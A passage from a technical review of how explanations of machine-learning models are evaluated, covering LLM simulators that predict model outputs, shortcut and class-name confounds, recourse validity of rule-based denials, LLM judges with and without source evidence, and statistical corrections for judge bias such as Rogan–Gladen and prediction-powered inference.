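2. It sees example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction.
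3. It predicts the classifier's output on new texts, without any explanation of those texts.

The score is the share of the LLM's predictions in the third phase that match the explained model's. Because the test is automated, Poché and colleagues could run 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars.

Poché and colleagues found that non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) ranked first with all three simulators they tried. In the full GPT-4o-mini experiments, two other methods, PCA and SVD, ranked below giving no explanation. They acknowledge having no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

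They also found that the explanations made no detectable difference when the prompt contained real class names such as "surgeon". They suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts, so they repeated the test with names such as "Class_0". The explanations then produced a clear gain.

### Which explanations helped

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) tests feature attributions and written rationales in the same way. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini, the simulator, saw the passage, one question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a second question about the same passage. It did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

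The attributions came from MExGen, the method that Urban tested on news summaries. Hong and Roth put its top-ranked sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also had GPT-4o-mini turn the attribution into a fluent sentence and told it to add nothing. The gains below are percentage-point increases in the share of answers that match exactly.

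| Explanation of the first answer | Average gain | Range over the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Top sentence in a template | 13.8 | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Top sentence and top word in a template | 8.6 | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.5 | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently | 2.1 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Top word in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 to 0.6 |

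The clumsy template with the top sentence did far better than the fluent rewriting. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the gain from rewriting shrank to 0.6 points. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency. That makes sense, because smoother wording gives the simulator no new information about the explained model. But the rewriter had to produce one concise sentence and may have dropped words that the template kept, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. It does show that greater fluency didn't make up for whatever the rewriting lost. A judge with fluency bias could easily have preferred the rewriting.

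The large gain from written reasoning calls for caution because most of it remained when Hong and Roth showed the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Llama's reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted the other two models. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, which has little to do with how Llama works.

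Some reasoning may have revealed the answer to the second question. In one published example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning meant to explain the first answer includes the observation that the passage doesn't mention that office. The simulator then correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. If this happened often, the gain partly measures how much the two questions overlap.

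### Self-explanations and the human check

The same researchers, Hong and Roth, compared LLM simulators with people in an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge and produced follow-up questions in seven ways, for example by replacing a key term or changing "all" to "some".

Explanations raised the weaker LLM simulator's accuracy by about 0.30 and the stronger one's by about 0.15. The stronger simulator had less to gain because it already predicted more answers correctly without explanations. Reasoning written before the answer did no better than a justification written afterwards, as Chen and colleagues had also found. The large advantage for reasoning written first in the June comparison may therefore depend on that study's use of two questions about one passage.

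Explanations also made the simulators less likely to predict that the model would repeat its first answer on the follow-up. This effect was usually strongest when the first answer was wrong.

The human results were much weaker. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. A difference this small could easily be chance. Their confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe an explanation that persuaded a volunteer without helping. It compared mail carriers with people in riskier jobs, and the volunteer took this as a sign that the model would call police work dangerous.

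The LLM simulator matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, which is far too low for it to replace them. The gains from explanations are also hard to compare, because people had to guess every time, while the LLM first judged whether the explained model's answer could be inferred. If overall accuracy counts not guessing as a failure, an explanation can raise it just by making the simulator guess more often. This would be the same shift in decision criterion that plausible explanations caused in the JUPE experiment.

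#### The same answer explained by another model

Mayne and colleagues give the strongest evidence for self-explanations. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The two cases in a pair came from real data and mostly differed in one or two features. Averaged over five simulators, every model's explanations improved prediction, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%.

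Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The replacements scored between 28.0% and 33.2%, while the models' own explanations scored between 30.2% and 35.9%. They see the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. They may be right, but the replacements still scored about nine tenths as high, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the explained model's reasoning. Researchers who want to claim that a method reveals how a model works need this kind of replacement as a control, because a baseline without explanations is too easy to beat.

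Explanations that improve predictions on average can also be harmful in individual cases. In 5% to 15% of predictions, the explanation led all five simulators to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid intervening when equal numbers of people were at risk. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

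### Solving the task instead of simulating the model

In September 2026, some of ConSim's developers published a critique of the test, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They first repeated the ConSim experiments with new classifiers and a different simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B. The ranking was broadly the same, with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), ICA and a variant of NMF scoring better than giving no explanation, and PCA and SVD near the bottom.

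They then examined what the simulators were doing. Each test used 40 texts from one of six datasets, such as short biographies to sort by profession or film reviews to sort by sentiment. The classifier had labelled half the texts correctly and half incorrectly, so a simulator should not be able to score well just by classifying the texts itself. If it always gave the correct label, it would match the classifier's output on half the texts and score 0.5.

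In the barest condition, the simulator got only the task description and the class names. It saw no explanations and none of the classifier's predictions, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Let *r* be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and *e* the share of its errors:

score = ½ *r* + ½ *e*

The first term can't exceed 0.5, so a score of 0.7 requires *e* to be at least 0.4, meaning the simulator predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, including which wrong label the classifier chose. If the simulator failed to predict a tenth of the correct outputs, it must have predicted half of the mistakes.

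The simulator can do this without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same ambiguous texts mislead both models in the same way. Some of the datasets' labels may also be wrong, in which case both models give a sensible answer that is counted as an error. Either way, a researcher who saw 0.7 for an explanation method could easily believe that the simulator had learned about the classifier's peculiarities from the explanations.

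Poché and colleagues call this the shortcut hypothesis: the simulator's predictions come mainly from its prior knowledge of the task, and explanations change them only slightly. Several other results fit it:

- Simulators gave the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time whichever two prompts one compares, including the one with only class names.
- On film reviews, their predictions followed the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time in the barest condition. With every prompt, they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time.
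- Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even where it would disagree, generally lowered its score.

The clearest example concerns biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. For the class "dentist", the first concept from the SAE listed terms such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence in favour. The first concept from SVD listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against, and SVD displayed no concept for surgeons. Most readers would find the SAE explanation far more informative, but both methods scored .712.

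With three of the four simulators, concept explanations generally added one to three points over the matching baseline. Attributions gave a significant gain only with Qwen, and rationales gave no significant gain with any simulator. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations than without. LIME came first among ten attribution methods, but none of the 45 pairwise differences was statistically significant.

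These results do not prove that simulators ignore explanations because, as Poché and colleagues acknowledge, the explanations may have contained little useful information. But when the baseline is this high and the predictions this stable, it is hard to tell from the test whether an explanation was useless or the simulator didn't need it.

### The control that names the class

ConSim addressed this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". The simulator then can't classify a text from prior knowledge alone, and must infer what each label means from the examples and explanations.

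When class names are hidden, the simulator has to work out which class each label stands for, and an explanation can help with this without describing the classifier. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a control explanation in which every concept is simply a class, so the prediction "surgeon" is explained by the concept "surgeon". This is redundant when the names are visible, and the control scored within 0.002 of no explanation. With the names hidden, the simulator can learn from the control that "Class_0" means surgeon and go back to classifying texts by itself.

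When the names were hidden, the control beat every real concept method. It scored 0.138 above no explanation and 0.022 above the SAE, the best of the real methods. The SAE therefore scored about 0.116 above no explanation. The score doesn't show how much of that gain came from information about the classifier, because a list containing "teeth" and "Dentistry" reveals the hidden name almost as clearly as the word "dentist" does.

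Also hiding class names inside the explanations would not solve this, because synonyms and related words would still reveal the classes. Removing every revealing word would leave little of a concept explanation to test.

### Less reward for style, more room for assumptions

Despite these flaws, simulation tests have an advantage over ratings because they penalize persuasive falsehoods, which a misled judge would score higher. A misled simulator makes wrong predictions, and these lower the explanation's score. Extra length also doesn't raise the score unless it improves the predictions. The poor result for fluent rewriting is consistent with this.

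However, the simulator fills in missing details with its own assumptions, as models also do in conversation. GPT-4o did this in the iris study, where its accuracy did not differ with and without explanations. If the simulator's assumptions already fit the explained model, every method's gain is small and chance can decide the ranking. Otherwise, the method that happens to correct those assumptions ranks first, and a simulator with different assumptions might favour another method.

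Researchers can instead train a simulator for the purpose, but the results may differ. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a copy of the explained model's architecture to imitate the model's outputs with the help of explanations, and uses the score to approximate how useful the explanations are to people. In their June comparison, Hong and Roth also trained small student models on explanations. The results agreed well with the LLM simulator's for written reasoning, but agreement was weak or negative for attributions in templates.

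Explanations can help a weak simulator but mislead a strong one. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found this in *Would this change your answer?*, where they trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations misled strong simulators because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

#### Behaviour that the task does not predict

Karvonen and colleagues also built a test in which the simulator can rely less on solving the task itself. An LLM agent searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The simulator sees the original conversation and has to estimate whether such an edit would change the behaviour,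 and knowing the right answer to the programming question helps little with that.

They used the test on three tools that read a model's internal activity, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the main simulator. None of the tools improved its predictions, and results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' outputs did change the simulator's predictions, making some better and others worse. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour in question but hardly ever connected them. For one tool, the output explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. The lack of improvement here therefore reflects the explanations, but only their value for predicting the effects of edits.

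#### Recommendations

In the September critique, explanations helped most when the simulator could not easily solve the task. The clearest gains were on an emotion dataset with closely related labels, such as anger and annoyance, or admiration and approval. The classifier did poorly on this dataset and the simulators' baseline was also lower, so the simulators had more to learn about the classifier and more room to improve.

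Poché and colleagues recommend new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from its training. They also recommend including more of the explained model's errors, because simulating the model differs from solving the task only when the model is wrong. Any test with hidden class names should include a control that reveals only the names. If an explanation method doesn't beat this control, the test gives no evidence that the method explains anything about the model.

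For reliability, researchers should also use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report each one's results separately, because an average would hide a reversal like Llama's. They should repeat the test often enough to get stable estimates and report the size of each difference along with its significance. The critique covers only simulators with up to 15 billion parameters, run without reasoning, on datasets they had probably encountered in training. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they are also better at solving the task without them.

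Researchers could also report the two parts of the score, *r* and *e*, separately. Suppose two methods both raise a simulator's score from 0.70 to 0.75. The first raises *r* from 0.9 to 1.0 and leaves *e* at 0.5, so it has only helped the simulator classify texts correctly. The second leaves *r* at 0.9 and raises *e* from 0.5 to 0.6, so it has helped the simulator predict the explained model's mistakes.

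## What the judge is asked and what evidence it sees

Changing the question in an ordinary judge prompt can provide some of the benefit of a prediction test. In a November 2026 experiment, two judges could barely tell useful explanations from useless ones when asked about correctness, but could do so very well when asked about consequences. The prompt contained all the evidence those judges needed, whereas judges of explanations often lack such evidence.

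### A true reason that does not help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studies explanations of decisions made by written rules instead of a trained classifier. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars admission. Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation.

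The explanation is true. But if the family brings its assets below the limit and reapplies, the agency will turn it down again because of the home.

Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would turn the denial into an approval while everything else stays the same. The request itself must also stay the same, since advising a student to apply for a different grant does not help them get this one. Let x be the case, D the decision rule, and Δ the cited facts other than those that define the request. The explanation is recourse-valid if and only if

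D(y) = allow for some case y that differs from x only in Δ

A reason here is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are. The housing case has two reasons, {assets} and {home}. Changing the assets leaves {home} in place, which is enough for a denial. The cited facts must include at least one fact from every reason, so citing one true reason is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others. For example, a building might turn away visitors who have no badge and arrive after hours, and also visitors who have no badge and want to enter a restricted floor. Someone turned away for both reasons needs to hear only one, because getting a badge removes both.

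We can therefore predict from the rules alone when a true reason will not be enough. Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs, covering food assistance, public housing, student aid, document sharing, a code-hosting site and two checks on software containers. In six of them, no single reason was enough in 95% to 100% of denials with two or more reasons. On the code-hosting site, the reasons shared a fact about the user's role, and one reason was always enough. Every possible combination of facts has equal weight in these percentages, so they are not rates for real applicants.

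Twenty LLMs then explained 210 denials with more than one reason. Another LLM listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program computed whether changing them could reverse the decision. Four of the models show how far correctness and usefulness can diverge:

| Model that wrote the explanations | Named a true reason | Recourse-valid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 88% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92% | 40% |
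| Gemma-4-31B | 80% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 99% |

Gemma-4-31B would rank last among these models on correctness, although nearly all of its explanations could help the applicant. Across all 20 models, whether an explanation named a true reason predicted its recourse validity no better than chance (AUROC 0.49).

Useful explanations may also need to be longer, so here too, controlling for length could remove credit they deserve. When the prompt asked for every rule behind the denial, Gemma-3-12B's share of recourse-valid explanations rose from 23% to 84%. The 11 smallest models cited 4.6 facts on average with this prompt, up from 3.3.

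Recourse validity is a generous standard because it credits an explanation if any change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation recommends a different change. When Arunkumar had three models say exactly what the person should change, the advice worked as written in only 59% to 64% of the recourse-valid explanations and in at most 2% of the others. An explanation can also pass by citing every fact the person could change, relevant or not, so the measure needs to be paired with a check for irrelevant facts.

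### Three questions for the same judge

Arunkumar then asked whether an LLM judge could replace the program. GPT-6 Luna, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B each rated 2,800 of the explanations. The prompt contained the case, the rules, the decision and the request that had to stay fixed. It asked for three ratings from 1 to 5:

- whether the reasons given were true of the case under the rules
- whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons and nothing else
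- how good the explanation was overall for the person who had made the request

The last three columns show how well each rating separated recourse-valid explanations from the rest, as an AUROC.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 on correctness | Correctness | Outcome | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

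When asked about correctness, the judges were often right to give high ratings, because most of the explanations named a true reason. The figures for correctness are low because these ratings gave almost no information about whether an explanation would help. Luna and Gemma could recognise useless explanations but did so only when the question called for it. Removing each judge's ratings of its own explanations hardly changed the results, so self-preference does not account for them.

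The overall quality rating looks nearly as good as the outcome rating, but the quality question came right after the outcome question in the same prompt. When Luna answered one question per call on 700 of the explanations, its outcome rating stayed about the same, at 0.97, while its quality rating fell from 0.94 to 0.89. The outcome question had evidently helped Luna rate quality, and this kind of carry-over between criteria makes their order matter. A researcher who used the quality question alone should expect a weaker result.

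Qwen did better on the vague question about quality than on the precise one about the outcome. Counting the facts that an explanation cites gives an AUROC of 0.75 on the full set of explanations, so Qwen's outcome ratings were probably less informative than this count. Asking about the outcome therefore helps only if the judge can work out the answer.

Strong judges can also fail when the question is specific. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, asked judges whether justifications of rule-based decisions were complete, and gave them an explicit list of what a complete justification must contain. In one example, two justifications correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline and overlooks a valid waiver, while the other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. Among justifications of correct decisions, the best of 18 evaluators reached an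 AUROC of only 0.57, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.56. Sol's AUROC was 0.71 when the set also included justifications of wrong decisions, so much of its apparent ability came from noticing wrong decisions.

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark sets a strict standard, because a justification that proves the decision still counts as incomplete if it skips a required condition. The task may also be harder than Arunkumar's, because judging completeness requires working out everything the text should have contained, whereas judging outcomes requires following one change through the rules. The two studies used different cases and judges, so this is only a possible explanation of the gap.

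### The same judge with and without the source

Luna could answer the outcome question because the prompt included the rules and the facts of the case. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how much such evidence contributes by changing only what the judge saw.

In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieves three passages and answers that they do not contain enough information. A judge that received only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs, since a careful system should usually report when it lacks information. When the judge also received the passages, it identified a price of $100 to $300 per square foot in the first one.

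The main comparison used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items the judge flags and the share of good items it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Providing the document improved accuracy far more than switching models did, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini. A better model can fill in facts missing from its prompt only from general knowledge, which will rarely cover a particular document or classifier.

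The source helped with all eleven groups of claims in this test, but it helped little or did harm on some other tasks. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. On translations out of English, it lowered the share of errors the judge found by 7 to 11 points. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source from another question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while the correct source reduced them to 7.5.

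The source a judge sees determines what it can check about an explanation method. A judge given the SHAP output in its prompt can check a narrative against the SHAP values but not against the classifier.

A judge that hasn't seen the source can also make a system's output worse if the system acts on its feedback. In a test of instruction following, responses met 84% of their requirements at first and 87% after the model was simply told to revise them. After feedback from a judge that had seen only the response, the share fell to 70%, because the model changed things that had been right. Hiding only the detailed requirements from the judge did almost as much harm. Developers who use a judge's feedback to improve explanations could introduce errors in the same way.

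### When a reference answer helps

A judge can be given a reference answer instead of the source. Zheng and colleagues found that a reference answer greatly reduced errors on maths questions. Kumar and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how many good answers exist. The table shows Gemini's balanced accuracy on news summaries and on factual questions with a single answer.

| Evidence beside the text to be judged | News summaries | Factual questions |
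|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For summaries, adding a correct reference removed most of the benefit of showing the judge the article. The judge wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%, apparently because it treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. A good summary can include facts that another good summary leaves out. On factual questions, a correct answer has to match the reference, so the comparison is much easier.

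Like a summary, an explanation can usually be written correctly in many ways. If the prompt includes a reference narrative describing the SHAP values, the judge could penalise other correct narratives for choosing different details. Showing the judge the SHAP output instead avoids this problem, because every correct narrative has to agree with it.

### Judges that cannot answer the question

Without a source or a reference, a judge has to rely on what it can work out itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences in *No Free Labels*, using 1,200 answers to questions on finance, maths and reasoning. Experts marked these answers, and the judges' own answers to the same questions, as correct or incorrect. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (kappa) when it had to choose which of two answers was correct.

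| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The expert's answer restored most of the agreement, which suggests that the missing answer was the main problem, though questions that GPT-4o gets wrong are probably harder to judge for other reasons too. On questions it could not answer, GPT-4o judged worse when it wrote out its own answer first, since it then compared both candidates with a wrong answer. The other four judges also agreed with the experts less on questions they had got wrong, at least when they had no reference. All five models are now old. Newer ones can answer more questions, but they should have the same problem with those they still get wrong.

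References also need checking. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers for the maths and reasoning questions in a popular benchmark were wrong or reached the right result by invalid steps. When they deliberately gave judges wrong references on questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall agreement with experts was 0.21, compared with 0.46 when they had no reference.

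Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, express the dependence on the judge's own ability in a formula. They assume that a judge without a reference works out its own answer, which is right with probability c, and accepts a candidate answer if the two match. If there are k possible answers and the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, it accepts a right answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c) / (k − 1). This gives

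AUROC = ½ × [1 + c − (1 − c) / (k − 1)]

With four possible answers, a judge that is right 70% of the time reaches an AUROC of 0.80, and one that is right 25% of the time reaches 0.50, the same as guessing. Shared mistakes lower the AUROC. For the 70% judge, it falls to 0.70 if the judge always makes the same mistake as the candidate when both are wrong. A judge of this kind therefore needs to answer the question better than chance, but that does not guarantee useful verdicts.

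A judge can also seem to tell right answers from wrong ones without reading them. Easy questions get more right answers, so a judge that gives high scores to every answer to an easy question will score above 0.5. Chen and colleagues remove this effect by comparing only answers to the same question. Researchers who test judges of explanations can likewise compare only explanations of the same prediction.

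The formula applies to questions with one right answer and no outside evidence. For faithfulness, the right answer is usually unknown, so nobody can measure c.

### Replacing the source with notes

Long sources are expensive and can be hard for a judge to use. One alternative is to extract the evidence first and judge from the extract. Singh (2026) tested this in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* on 1,500 pairs of answers with known human preferences. In the "locked" procedure, the model wrote down the evidence for and against each answer without choosing a winner, then chose in a second call from these notes alone. In a variant, the model assessed the two answers in separate calls before comparing the notes. The table shows how often the verdict agreed with the human preference.

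| Procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Evidence written first, answers still visible | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Verdict from the notes alone | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Verdict from separate notes on each answer | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Asking for evidence did no harm as long as the judge could still see the answers. When it could see only the notes, agreement fell by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5, and the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the answers rose by 9.5 and 8.0 points. This is probably because the notes leave out details that the judge cannot recover in the second call. But the procedure changed several things, including the number of calls, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. The human preferences are also not a measure of correctness.

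This is a drawback of Tapwal and colleagues' proposed remedy for misleading labels, in which the judge scores texts from its own notes. Such a judge may be less sensitive to labels because it has less information of every kind. Keeping the original texts in the final prompt, without their labels, avoids this trade-off.

Selecting sentences from a source seems a safer way to shorten it than restating it. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source and raised slightly more false alarms. Having the judge restate a long source before judging lowered its accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were largely faithful.

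An incomplete record can mislead a judge even when the prompt also contains the full evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had judges check answers that cited outdated internet standards. The prompt described the old standard and its replacement. In some runs it also included a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had removed the relevant entry from that record, so it listed the old standard as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 errors each judge caught.

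| Judge | Descriptions only | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the first three judges, but false alarms also rose. A list of the five most important features is also an incomplete record. A judge may assume that a feature missing from the list had no influence and mark down an explanation that correctly mentions it. Labelling the list as incomplete would be a sensible precaution, but nobody has tested whether it works for explanations.

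### Finding out which judge is strong enough

Arunkumar's three judges looked similar on the correctness question, but their ratings of outcomes differed greatly in reliability. Only a comparison with the program's exact answers showed that Luna's outcome ratings were reliable and Qwen's were not. Model size would have been a poor guide, since Qwen has 27 billion parameters and the much better Gemma has 31 billion. Arunkumar concludes that the exact check is the only way to know which judge is strong enough to use.

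Researchers can do part of this check for many explained models. For example, anyone who can run a churn classifier can change the features an explanation cites and see whether the prediction changes. Trying every combination of values may take too long, but testing one recommendation takes a single run. A researcher could check a sample of explanations this way and use the results to choose a judge for the rest.

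Researchers have no reliable way to check whether a chatbot's account of its own reasoning is faithful, so they have no reliable labels to test a judge against. They can test judges on systems whose workings they know, such as housing rules or small networks built to follow a given program. But a judge that does well on those systems may still be too weak to assess a chatbot, and researchers could not tell this from its ratings alone.

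## How judge bias changes the ranking of explanation methods

A judge can be wrong about many individual explanations and still put two explanation methods in the right order. For a comparison, what matters is whether its errors favour one method:

observed gap = true gap + (bias for A − bias for B)

A judge's bias for a method is the average amount by which it overrates that method's explanations. If the judge scores every explanation half a point too high, the biases for methods A and B cancel when the two are compared. If it overrates only flowing prose by half a point, and only B produces prose, B gains half a point on A. A bias toward length or markdown has the same effect when one method's explanations are longer or use more markdown. The ranking reverses when B's gain from bias exceeds A's true lead, so a judge that can tell a good method from a poor one may still misrank two methods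 of similar quality.

Very large biases sometimes cancel when a judge compares two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two small models' reasoning on multiple-choice questions. On law questions, it estimated the models' accuracy at 72.3% and 69.8%, but the true figures were 33.4% and 30.8%. It overestimated each model by about 39 points, yet its estimate of the gap between them was 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6. Fiedler considers this luck, and a second judge put the weaker model ahead on the same questions.

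### A ranking that reverses

Suppose method A puts SHAP values into a plain template and method B writes fluent narratives. Of 100 explanations from each method, 70 of A's and 60 of B's are valid, meaning a check against the explained model confirms them. The judge accepts 90% of the valid explanations from both methods. It also accepts 30% of A's invalid explanations and 70% of B's invalid explanations, which read better.

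| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations | 70 | 60 |
| Valid explanations accepted | 63 | 54 |
| Invalid explanations accepted | 9 | 28 |
| Pass rate | 72% | 82% |
| Bias in points | +2 | +22 |

A's true lead is 10 points, the difference in bias is −20, and so the judge reports a lead of 10 points for B.

Judging more explanations narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias. With 100 independent explanations per method, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −22 to +2 points, so a careful researcher would not declare a winner. With 10,000 per method, it runs from −11.2 to −8.8, which excludes zero, so the researcher would confidently choose the wrong method.

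If the judge accepted 30% of the invalid explanations from both methods, B's pass rate would be 66%, and A would lead by 6 points instead of 10. Equal error rates therefore shrink the gap but keep the order. In this example, the order reverses only if the judge accepts more than 45% of B's invalid explanations.

### Correcting the pass rates

Epidemiologists have a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent form for LLM judges. For explanations it becomes:

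valid share = (pass rate − false acceptance) / (true acceptance − false acceptance)

True acceptance is the share of valid explanations that the judge accepts, and false acceptance is the share of invalid ones. The formula recovers the right figures for both methods:

A: (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.70

B: (0.82 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.60

To use it, researchers need human labels (or another independent check) for some explanations to estimate the two acceptance rates. Estimating one pair of rates for the judge and applying it to every method can leave the ranking wrong. In the example, the judge accepted 37 of the 70 invalid explanations, a pooled false-acceptance rate of 52.9%. Using that rate for both methods gives 51.5% for A and 78.5% for B, so the order is still wrong and B's false lead grows from 10 points to 27.

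A shared correction cannot change which method ranks higher, because it subtracts the same number from both pass rates and divides both results by the same positive number. The division also widens the gap between the methods. Fixing the order therefore requires separate labels for each method.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from the labels. It shows that old labels remain usable on new data if the judge's error rates stay the same, even if the share of right answers changes. But a judge with fluency bias has different error rates for plain and fluent explanations, so labels for method A don't transfer to method B.

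### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine labels with verdicts starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the estimate for one method is

valid share = share valid in the labelled sample + λ × (pass rate overall − pass rate in the labelled sample)

Suppose a researcher labels 100 of B's explanations and finds 64 valid. The judge passes 85 of those 100 but only 82% of B's explanations overall, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. Subtracting a fraction λ of this 3-point difference corrects the estimate. If λ is about one third, the estimate falls from 64% to 63%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise random error. If the judge's verdicts are only weakly correlated with validity, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

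Fiedler compared these corrections on real data. The table shows the estimated accuracy gap between Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The shared correction applied error rates from Qwen's answers to both models. The corrections in the last two columns used separate labels for each model.

| Subject | True gap | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | Separate corrections | PPI++ |
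|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.7 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |

The shared correction exaggerated the raw gap in every subject. In biology, its 95% interval put Gemma 19 to 49 points behind Qwen, although Gemma was actually ahead. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to decide whether that reasoning was accurate and sufficient. Some of the rejections may therefore have been reasonable, since a model can reach the right answer through poor reasoning. Either way, ranking the models by these verdicts gave the wrong order for accuracy.

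Separate corrections removed the confident error in biology but produced an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. The interval is so wide because the formula divides by Youden's J, the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. For Gemma's biology answers, J was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the estimated rates. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

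Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems. Readers can use these figures to spot a bad comparison, but not to confirm that a comparison is sound. On maths, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a statistically clear lead when the systems were practically tied.

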